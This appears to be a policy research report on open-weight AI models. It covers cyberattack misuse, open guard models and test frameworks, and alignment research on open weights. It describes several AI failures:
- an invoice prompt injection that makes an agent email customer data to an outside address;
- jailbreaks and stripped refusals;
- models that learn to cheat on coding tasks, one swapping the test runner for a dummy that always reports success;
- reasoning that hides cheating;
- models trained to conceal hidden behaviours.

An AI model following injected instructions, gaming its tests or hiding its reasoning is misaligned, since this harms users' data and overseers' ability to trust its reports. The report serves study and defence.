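At these prices, a group attacking hundreds of targets has good reason to avoid K3, which fits TeamT5's explanation of why hackers weren't using it. Resold access to a closed model may be cheaper than legitimate access to an open one, so keeping weights private wouldn't make attacks unaffordable. However, a reseller might not deliver the model it advertises, and the provider can close a stolen account.

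Attackers can also jailbreak commercial models. The security company Forescout finds that jailbreaks still work well enough to keep these models within attackers' reach, although the open-weight model DeepSeek 3.2 handled basic test tasks for less than $0.70. Anthropic has described a spying campaign, disrupted by the company in November 2025, in which attackers used an AI agent to coordinate the stages of their attack. They used about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic rates as medium-risk, but Anthropic argues that their harness set them apart. Skilled groups could probably build such a harness around any model they can get.

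But Anthropic disrupted that campaign. No provider can cut off a model running on a private server, so open weights probably help attackers most in long campaigns, where losing access halfway would be a serious setback. Bitsight found that forum members were discussing GLM and DeepSeek much more by August, and that some were removing the models' refusals themselves. This suggests that the marginal risk from open weights will grow as hosted services become stricter, unless developers make new models worse at hacking, as several in China have begun to do.

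The same comparison applies to defenders. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could have analysed the records by hand, tried an older open model or asked OpenAI for vetted access, not yet knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. This would probably have delayed the analysis by a few days. The delay matters because a company needs to know which passwords an intruder has seen to decide which ones to change first. But the published accounts don't show that GLM-5.2 stopped the attack.

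### What incident reports can't show

Researchers tend to catch careless attackers. Unit 42 learned about the operation in Zhuhai because the agent exposed its own files, and the think-tank case became known because somebody left thousands of screenshots on a public drive. Attackers who run models privately and avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in the record. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) reports that much of the criminals' AI tooling has already disappeared from public view as they move models without guardrails onto private systems.

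Developers of closed models can find misuse in their own logs and publish it. The developer of a downloaded model has no logs to search, so a count of published cases will tend to miss open-weight misuse. A lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that there was no misuse, though it doesn't show that many cases are missing.

It is often hard to tell which model an attacker used. A victim's logs usually show commands that a person or any of several models could have produced. When Hugging Face announced its intrusion, it thought the attacker might be using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. The intrusion turned out not to be an open-weight attack.

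Summaries can also overstate uncertain findings. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes the doubling of attacks to DeepSeek. TeamT5 had said that the hackers used a mix of open models, which it couldn't always identify. The doubling is also only a before-and-after comparison, so the groups might have attacked more for other reasons, such as new orders or more staff.

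No one knows how many attacks there are in total. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, but it sees only part of the world's networks and may have become better at recognising such attacks. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026). Investigators would have to identify the model in each case to work out what share involved open-weight models. The figure also predates the rise the NCSC reported in November.

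Defensive use is even harder to count, because a security team that stops an attack with an open-weight model has little reason to announce it, and failed attacks rarely make the news. Hugging Face published its experience partly because it had to explain a breach. The record could easily omit most of the benefit and much of the harm.

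## Open tools for testing and supervising agents

People who run a downloaded agent have to set up its external safeguards themselves, but governments, companies and non-profits give away test frameworks, guard models, and harnesses with permissions and logs. The test frameworks are good. Guard models are much weaker because developers trained the best-known ones on chat, and these miss most harmful actions in an agent's record. Nobody knows how many deployers use any of these tools.

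### What is available

Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs structured tests on a model, scores them and keeps detailed logs. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that it can also run a model's untrusted code inside a sandbox, which any test of an agent needs. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect. In June 2026, AISI also published a playbook on the infrastructure that supports a test, including how to host the largest open-weight models.

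Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, mainly tests how a model behaves, rather than what it can do. An "auditor" model simulates a situation, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for problems such as deception. Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) examines one behaviour in depth. A researcher specifies the behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios and measures how often the behaviour occurs and how severe it is. In their tests, Bloom reliably distinguished ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones.

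A model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. According to Anthropic, version 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and harness the model would have in real use. That should be especially useful for agents, whose behaviour depends heavily on the harness.

The main open guard models are OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Nvidia offers guard models and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks around a model. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) lists several newer tools, including Shieldstral, an Apache 2.0-licensed guard model from Mistral, and Nvidia's OpenShell, which limits what an agent can access and do.

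OpenHands is a harness for coding agents that works with many models. Brennan explains in *OpenHands Joins the Open Secure AI Alliance* that a company can run it on its own machines, decide where the agent's commands execute and review what the agent did. Nvidia's NOOA is a research framework for making an agent's behaviour easier to trace and audit.

| Tool | Licence | Maintainer | Recent milestone | Evidence of use |
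|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | MIT | AISI | Playbook, June 2026 | Apollo, METR and governments; over 240 contributors |
| Petri | Open source | Meridian Labs | Version 3.0, May 2026 | Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5; AISI |
| Bloom | Open source | Anthropic | Joined to Petri, May 2026 | Published results on 16 models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Apache 2.0 | OpenAI | Ready-made teen policies, March 2026 | OpenAI uses a similar internal model |
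| Llama Guard | Meta's custom licence | Meta | Version 4, April 2025 | Common baseline in research |
| Qwen3Guard | Apache 2.0 | Alibaba | First release, September 2025 | Common baseline in research |
| OpenHands | MIT | OpenHands | Joined the Alliance, 2026 | Over 80,000 stars on GitHub |
| NOOA | Open source | Nvidia | First release, July 2026 | Too new to judge |

The test frameworks have the best evidence of use, because named organisations depend on them. GitHub stars work like bookmarks, so they show interest in OpenHands but not how many people run it or with which settings.

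### How a guard model judges an action

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices, and company policy allows customer data to be sent only to company addresses. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to an outside auditor. The agent follows the instruction and requests a call to its email tool.

The harness pauses the call and assembles the guard's input. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the user's request, the tool descriptions, everything the agent has done and seen so far, and the proposed action. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the written policy goes in the system message, the part of the input reserved for standing instructions, and the material to judge goes in the user message. The guard applies the policy by checking whether the attachment is customer data and whether the address belongs to the company, then returns a label, with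 its reasons if the company wants them. The harness can then run the call, block it or ask a person.

StepGuard's answer has up to four parts: whether the action is safe, whether the context contains a source of risk, what kind of risk it is, and which step was unsafe. The first two are separate because a hidden instruction does no harm if the agent ignores it. A guard that raised an alarm at every suspicious invoice would stop agents that were behaving well.

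Since the policy is ordinary text, a company can change it without retraining the guard, but somebody has to write it well. OpenAI and ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, published OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* to help with this. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) points out that OpenAI has kept the policies behind its own safety systems private. OpenAI did release policies for protecting teenagers in March 2026, but a company supervising a coding agent needs very different rules.

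### Guards trained on chat often miss what agents do

In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 agent records. They built the records from runs in which an agent had completed its task properly. A program then introduced one fault, such as a password passed to a weather tool, and cut the record off at that point. This gave them realistic records in which they knew exactly which step was wrong.

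In the basic test, models only had to judge whether a record was safe. Llama Guard 3 caught 19% of the unsafe records and Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 11%. Their false alarm rates were low, at 2.5% and 1.2%. The general model gpt-oss-120b caught 54% but also flagged 35% of the harmless records. These scores somewhat understate how well the guards do their job, because many of the faults were technical errors, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, which a safety guard isn't built to find. But Llama Guard also caught fewer than 4% of the prompt injections, which a safety guard clearly should detect.

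Changing the question greatly reduced false alarms. Alibaba's general model Qwen3-14B flagged 86% of harmless records when asked whether they were safe. When Chen and colleagues instead asked it to name the broad type of risk, it flagged 16% of the harmless records and still caught 83% of the unsafe ones. Companies could probably get much better results from their existing models by giving them specific categories.

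Zheng and colleagues compared guards on two tasks: judging a completed run and judging the next action before it happens. The table gives average accuracy.

| Guard | Parameters | Completed runs | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 46.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 54.7% | 75.6% |
| AgentDoG, built for agents | 4 billion | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard, built for agents | 7 billion | 71.5% | 84.0% |
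| StepGuard, built for agents | 4 billion | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4, a closed general model | – | 83.0% | 81.3% |

The accuracy figures in the last column make the two chat guards look better than they are. On the prompt injection half of that test, Qwen3Guard got about 71% right but caught no unsafe actions. Most of the actions were safe, so a guard that approved everything would score as well. Both chat guards did much better on the other half, which consists of openly harmful requests and so is more like the chats they were built to check.

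Better training data seems to fix much of this. StepGuard's training data includes generated pairs of runs that are identical up to one decision, after which the agent acts unsafely in one and safely in the other. It also includes harmless runs with the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a warning. When StepGuard supervised an open-weight Qwen agent, it cut successful attacks by 77%, while the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

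*BraveGuard* (2026) found something similar for agents that operate a computer. Existing guards averaged 39% accuracy on long runs, while guards retrained on suitable examples averaged 82%. The retrained guards, which included versions of Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, had an advantage because their training and test data came from the same generator. However, one of them also did well on a separate benchmark in a different format.

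*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) observes that guards and their tests focus on forbidden actions. An agent that finds a data leak and never reports it has taken no forbidden action, so a typical guard would not flag the failure.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent guard produces mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and that a guard catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 actions:

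| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful actions | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 harmless actions | 1,998 | 97,902 |

The guard raises 2,093 alarms, and 95 of them are right, or about 4.5%. In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful, c the share of those that the guard catches and f the share of harmless actions that it flags, the share of alarms that are right is:

c × b ÷ (c × b + f × (1 − b))

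The guard would have to flag fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless actions for half of its alarms to be correct. Catching the 5% of harmful actions it misses would hardly change the share of alarms that are correct.

Measured false alarm rates are often far above 2%. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), a monitor with 8 billion parameters, looking for cheating, flagged 26% to 35% of the runs in which an agent had succeeded honestly. At the lower rate, if 1 run in 1,000 involved cheating, fewer than 1 in 250 alarms would be correct, even if the monitor caught every cheat. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether larger models could tell when an agent had made a decision that its user should hear about. Given the raw records, the open-weight GLM-5.3 caught 46% to 72% of such decisions across three sets of samples and raised false alarms in 24% to 36% of the other cases. Presenting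 the evidence with the paper's own method reduced false alarms to between 12% and 16% and improved detection. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, had a higher false alarm rate, reaching 88% in one set.

False alarms take time to investigate, and *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) cites evidence that they make people less willing to respond to later alarms. A person who has dismissed 20 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the 21st even if it is real.

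A second check makes alarms more reliable. OpenAI, for example, uses small, fast classifiers to pick out conversations about subjects such as biology, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. If a second guard had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only 40 of the 1,998 false ones, so 69% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the second guard will do worse, because an action that confused one model is likely to confuse another.

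Firm limits on what an agent can do avoid much of the problem. If a harness gives an agent no access to the payroll system, no guard has to decide whether a payroll transfer is suspicious. It makes sense to rule out the worst actions this way and keep guards for actions that are sometimes legitimate.

### Long runs and sub-agents

A false alarm becomes more likely as a run gets longer. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless actions is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 87% for 100 actions and over 99% for 300. *AgentDoG* (2026) describes the usual way of scoring chat guards on agents, which marks a whole run as unsafe if the guard flags any turn. Under that rule, a guard with this error rate would mark almost every long run as unsafe, even if every action were harmless.

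Kimi K2.6 can direct up to 300 sub-agents, which share up to 4,000 steps. If each step is one action, a guard that checks every action and has a 2% false alarm rate would raise about 80 false alarms per job. At a minute each, a person would need 80 minutes to clear them, and a company that ran 50 such jobs a day would need about 67 hours of checking a day. The real burden should be lighter, because a guard may flag the same harmless command dozens of times and the operator can approve that command once.

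An agent's history can also be too long for a guard model to process. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard from gpt-oss, whose context window is 131,072 tokens, so it can't process the full history of an agent that uses a million. The harness has to shorten the history, and it may leave out information the guard needs to recognize that the next action is harmful. Splitting work among sub-agents makes this worse. One might collect customer records for a report while another uploads a file for a partner, and a guard that checks each sub-agent's history separately could approve both actions, even if the file contains those records.

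A guard may not check every action an agent takes. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) shows that a control checks only the actions that pass through the point where it is installed, and that sub-agents don't necessarily inherit it.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, less than a week after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face. Its stated aim is to build an open set of defences for every part of an agent, from its identity and permissions to its logs. It started with nearly 40 organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, and had more than 120 by 4 August. Microsoft, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation joined, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI weren't among the first members.

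Much of what the members brought already existed. Hugging Face, for instance, contributed Safetensors, a file format developers had used for years that stops a downloaded model from running hidden code. SAFE, a proposed incident exchange, is newer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, companies would confidentially report incidents and near misses, and an independently governed group would turn them into shared tests and guidance. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in the article that near misses would be the most valuable part because companies rarely publish them. As of September, SAFE was still a request for comments.

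The Alliance is also a lobbying effort. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* asks governments to avoid blanket restrictions on open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. The statement claims that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the intrusion, which is more than Hugging Face's own account supports. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) is more candid about the risks, accepting that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

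The Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees standards such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. A common protocol should make it easier for one permission system or log to work with many agents, though it doesn't require anyone to use either.

### Are the tools keeping pace?

Open testing produces the first published safety results quite quickly when a model is released. AISI and its American counterpart published results on Kimi K3 four days before anyone could download it, and Gray Swan's tracker covered Kimi K3.1 Pro 27 days after its weights came out. These were mostly short tests, though, and METR hasn't added an open-weight model to its measurements of long tasks since November 2025.

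Guard models have been slower to appear. Open-weight agents that could use tools for long stretches were available in 2025, but most guards trained specifically on agents' actions appeared during 2026. They are also tested on short runs. Runs in *ATBench* (2026), one of the standard benchmarks, average about nine steps, and those in a newer set of longer runs average 33, while agents now take thousands. ATBench also covers only completed runs, so it can't show whether a guard would have stopped the harm in time. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy held up as their records got longer, which is encouraging, but those records came from tasks with a handful of tool calls rather than day-long jobs.

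Evidence from real use is even scarcer. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) reviewed 50 papers on the security of open agent systems and found only one that reported direct experience of deployment. None of the ten benchmarks it examined tested whether agents stayed within their declared permissions.

Governments and AI companies pay for most of the important tools. In IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC worries that open-source software depends on people working for free, which makes it hard to validate. This worry applies less to Inspect, which a government institute backs, than to guards that academics release with a paper and may never update. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Petri to the non-profit in May 2026 so that outsiders would see its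 results as neutral. Inspect's creator founded Meridian, so two of the most important test frameworks now depend partly on one organisation.

The weakest evidence concerns how many deployers switch the tools on. Several studies have counted what agent software offers or documents:

- *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that 40% of the projects it studied kept no log of security events, 35% kept only simple text logs, and 17% ran agents with no isolation.
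- *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented guardrails for 9 of 30 deployed agents, and documented sandboxing for another 9. Platforms for building agents mostly left guardrails to their customers.
- *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) found that 7 of 12 public agent systems and harnesses captured structured logs.

These figures could be too high or too low. A company may add its own logging to a harness that has none, or switch off the approval prompts in one that has them because they slow the agent down. Hosting companies could resolve part of this uncertainty by publishing what share of their agent traffic passes through a guard.

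*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* also judged that working controls in the harness, such as permissions, sandboxes and monitors, would have fully prevented 40 of 52 recorded incidents. That figure is probably too high, because hindsight makes it easy to see which control would have helped, and the paper argues for such controls. Even if the true number were half that, wider use of existing tools would prevent many accidents.

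### Honest and malicious deployers

These tools help people who want their agents to act safely. A company that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its customers' emails can test it with Inspect, restrict it with a sandbox and have a guard check each message before it goes out. Outsiders can hijack that model so often that it would be careless to run it without these protections.

Someone who runs an agent to attack others will leave the tools off, however good they are. Open guards also help attackers slightly, because an attacker can download the guard their target uses and revise a prompt injection until it gets through. A company can make this harder by writing its own policy and keeping it private.

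Hosts can run a guard on the traffic of customers who would never choose to use one. False alarms are a serious obstacle, though, since a host that blocked 2% of harmless actions would soon lose its honest customers. Hosts would do better to look for accounts that trigger alarms repeatedly than to act on single alarms.

The test frameworks can also help against attackers who run private copies, if developers use the frameworks before release for the kind of worst-case testing OpenAI did on gpt-oss.

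## Alignment research done on open weights

Open weights let outside researchers run safety experiments that they can't run through hosted services, such as reading a model's internal activations or deliberately training it to misbehave. In some of this work, researchers have checked alarming results from closed laboratories and reproduced them only in part. It is much less clear how far findings on open models apply to the leading closed ones, or whether the benefits of this research outweigh the help that open release gives attackers.

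### What researchers need the weights for

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compares 258 papers that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models. Two thirds of the first group involved fine-tuning a model, and 27% involved examining its internals. The papers on closed models almost always involved only prompting. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but OpenAI's service accepted at most 512 megabytes of data and didn't show customers what changed inside the model. Miller and colleagues selected the first group for needing weights, so their comparison shows how researchers use weights but not how much research depends on them.

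Some experiments need only slightly more access than a hosted service provides. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) measured how readily models agree in many languages with a user who is wrong. It compared the probabilities a model gave to fixed answers rather than grading written replies, because graders can't tell flattery from confusion when a model writes a language badly. Closed services didn't reveal the full probabilities, so the study used open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

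Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same downloaded model, while developers of closed models retire old versions. Miller and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT's mathematical ability in which the researchers couldn't find out which version they were testing.

### Reading and steering activations

The activations in each layer of a model are hard to interpret, because a single number may respond to several unrelated subjects. A sparse autoencoder converts them into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, so that each entry, called a feature, is more likely to stand for one concept. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the basic formula:

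c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Here x is the original activations, c is the list of features, M and b are learned numbers, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. A second step reconstructs x from c, and the accuracy of the reconstruction shows how much information the features preserve.

The largest open collection of interpretability tools is probably Gemma Scope 2, which covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes transcoders, which help researchers trace a computation through several layers. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. Few universities could afford that, so publishing the finished tools helps researchers considerably more than publishing the weights alone.

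Open weights also let outsiders check interpretability tools. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether the published descriptions of Gemma's features still apply when the same text appears in another language, script or wording. The researchers repeated their main analysis on three sizes of Gemma and on a Llama model.

Steering vectors are a simpler tool. A researcher subtracts a model's typical activations without some behaviour from those with it. Adding the resulting vector while the model runs pushes it towards the behaviour. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applied this to 20 safety-related behaviours in the written reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It scored how well each vector v could detect its behaviour:

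separation = average cos(v, a₁) − average cos(v, a₀)

The activations a₁ come from sentences that show the behaviour and a₀ from sentences that don't, and cos measures how similar in direction two sets of activations are. The middle layers gave the best separation. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used steering to make three open reasoning models safer, but didn't steer closed models because their activations weren't available.

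Little of this work is on R1 itself. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, which has 671 billion. A model trained this way can learn to write similar reasoning without producing it in the same way, so these results are weaker evidence about R1.

### Does learning to cheat make a model worse in other ways?

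In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere, for instance by sabotaging work or helping malicious users. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Outsiders couldn't investigate the cause because they had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training.

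In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI rebuilt the experiment with open models. They took programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%, and left three loopholes in the grading, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then used reinforcement learning to train two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and both gpt-oss models.

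In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most settings. In the other, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts describing the loopholes, then left the loopholes out of the prompt. The Olmo models learned to cheat, but the gpt-oss models didn't.

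Cheating spread unevenly to other behaviour. In one of the worst runs, the smaller Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but its rates on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Golechha and colleagues think larger models or more varied loopholes might produce a stronger effect.

Olmo's developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training, so the team could add the invented articles before any chat training, much as Anthropic had done. The team could also test the models between stages. Before any reinforcement learning, the articles alone made the larger Olmo model and gpt-oss-120b misbehave more, an effect Anthropic had not seen.

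The team also found something that Anthropic hadn't reported. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

reward − β × distance from the starting model

The smaller Olmo model cheated about as often with β at 0.02 as with β at zero, but at 0.02 its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Developers rely on written reasoning to catch cheating, so it would be a serious problem if a common training setting made that reasoning misleading. Golechha and colleagues made only a couple of these comparisons and don't claim to have established the cause.

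In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a much wider range of coding tasks, without telling the models about any loopholes. Both learned to cheat, and gpt-oss often wrote "let's cheat" first. In some runs, gpt-oss replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet neither model got noticeably worse on Anthropic's tests of broader misbehaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the models learned a set of tricks rather than a general drive to get rewards, but say their training may have been too weak.

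The choice of model can also affect the results. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of loophole. Each problem has one grader that can be fooled and one that can't, and a gap between their scores indicates cheating. EleutherAI first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, which hardly learned to cheat unless told to look for loopholes. It then fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 loopholes and tested them on the other 13. Qwen 3 32B and gpt-oss-20b both succeeded about 35% of the time when asked to cheat, but when not asked, gpt-oss-20b still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

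| Study | Models | How they met the loopholes | Learned to cheat | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Articles or prompt, then reinforcement learning | Yes | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, gpt-oss | Articles or prompt, then reinforcement learning | Mostly | Uneven |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, gpt-oss-120b | Reinforcement learning only | Yes | Almost none |
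| EleutherAI | Qwen 3 8B and 14B | Reinforcement learning only | Barely | Not tested |

These results don't refute Anthropic's, because the models, tasks and training all differed. But they are good evidence that cheating doesn't always lead to wider misalignment, and someone who read only the original study could easily have assumed that it does. Failed attempts may also be more common than the published record suggests. One commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post reports knowing of several unpublished ones.

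The researchers released the models from both replications, so other teams can examine them. But Yudelson and Ivanov kept their training tasks private, in case a developer collected them from the internet and trained on them by mistake. That seems a sensible precaution, though it means outsiders can't fully repeat the experiment.

### Models with planted flaws

Researchers also need models with known faults to test whether methods of finding faults work. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to hide one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

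The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many openings, which the flawed model continued as plain text without the usual chat format. Tools that read activations helped less. Sparse autoencoders made little difference, and steering models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

This is a reason not to assume that access to activations makes faults easy to find. Still, Sheshadri and colleagues needed the weights to build the flawed models, and many hosted chat services don't allow plain-text continuation.

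Planted flaws can be unrealistic in ways that favour some tools. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 models with planted flaws to their originals and found that differences in activations revealed the subject of the training, even when the models were processing unrelated text. Ordinary training has a mixture of goals, so it would probably leave much fainter traces.

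Training a model to follow hidden rules can damage its general abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published models to have the same hidden rules but better general abilities. The logit lens, an interpretability tool that translates activations into likely words, tended to work better on the models that had recovered most. A study using the damaged versions could therefore have underrated the tool.

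The two studies disagree about the remedy. The first recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible, while Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data could make models write worse. They prefer to blend the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_flawed

A q of 1 keeps the full flaw and a q of 0 removes it, so researchers can look for a value that keeps the flaw with less damage.

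Some planted flaws are also too weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their documented behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did.

### Publishing the recipe

Researchers can't tell from weights alone which training data caused a behaviour. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out that DeepSeek published more than 50 pages about V4 but only two paragraphs about its training data. They released the data, methods and results from their agent training, along with the finished models.

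One study ran more than 100 controlled experiments, changing one part of the training process at a time. Most of them fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 generated examples of an agent at work. The choice of tasks mattered most. Among 95 sources of tasks, models trained on the best and worst scored about 30 percentage points apart on a software engineering test. The strongest available model didn't necessarily generate the best training examples. The final 32-billion-parameter agent, trained on 100,000 examples, averaged 44.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model of its kind with open data.

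Each of the small training runs took 160 GPU-hours. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is $400 per run, or about $40,000 for 100 runs, excluding the cost of generating data and testing. A university group could afford to use the same method for safety research, for example by removing every attempt in which the agent cheated from the training data and measuring whether the new agent cheats less.

But OpenThoughts-Agent was a project to make agents more capable, and its recipe is just as useful to people who don't care about safety. The project is also open only for the last stage of training, because Alibaba hasn't published the data behind the original Qwen model. Olmo 3 is more useful for tracing a behaviour to its source, since its developers published the whole training process.

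### Do the findings apply to closed models?

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) defines what a stand-in model has to do. If τ is the effect of some change, such as a new safety method, then researchers need

τ(stand-in) = τ(target)

The two models can differ in general ability as long as the change affects both equally. This is hard to show when outsiders can't make the change to the closed model.

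Alignment results often differ between open models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) trained 12 of them on insecure code to see whether they would misbehave more generally, an effect called emergent misalignment. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both runs, and the gpt-oss models didn't. But Yudelson and Ivanov found emergent misalignment in gpt-oss-120b after similar training. If details of the training can reverse a result on the same open model, predicting a closed model's behavior from open-model results would be risky.

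Experiments that need only prompts can directly test whether results transfer between open and closed models. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared harmful material presented in a prompt as demonstrations with the same kind of material presented as documents. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, demonstrations led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions 41% of the time, and documents never did. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap and Kimi K2.5 a weak one, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. The last three were tested on only 32 answers per condition, so their true rates of misaligned answers could be as high as 9%. But the closed models differed from each other at least as much as from the open ones, so "closed models" may be too broad a category to generalise about.

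Differences in safety training could explain some of this. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on alignment, and closed models averaged 4.05, compared with 3.41 for open ones. A fix that helps a poorly trained open model might add little to a closed model that already behaves well. The tests may not transfer either. Golechha and colleagues found that graders designed for Claude misclassified confused or garbled answers from open models as signs of bad intentions, so they had to replace the graders.

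Model size is another obstacle. AISI's team didn't have the computing power to train models of 500 billion parameters or more without significant effort. Yudelson and Ivanov did train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, so outsiders can work at that scale, but they had more trouble finding good settings for it than for gpt-oss. Academics who can make only one or two attempts may be unable to tell whether a negative result is real or due to bad tuning.

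*Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their closed models. This could help because a small model built with the same data and methods should resemble the closed one more than an unrelated open model does. But much of the paper's evidence is about copying or compressing a large model's abilities, which doesn't show that a safety method will work equally well on the small model and the large one.

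### Does release help safety more than it helps attackers?

Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1's release with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. That is a real benefit. Findings that needed the weights and led developers to change how they train or monitor their models would be better evidence that it exceeds the harm than a count of papers. Researchers would also have to estimate whether an older open model would have been enough for the same research, and compare the benefit with the additional attacks the release made possible.

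Very little of the benefit to alignment research has been measured. Miller and colleagues classify how researchers use weights, and their clearest examples of wide adoption are methods that make models cheaper to run or fine-tune. At least seven other papers in their sample used one of these, a faster way to compute attention. Such methods help safety researchers, but also companies and attackers. Few studies have looked specifically at even the economic benefits of open weights, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

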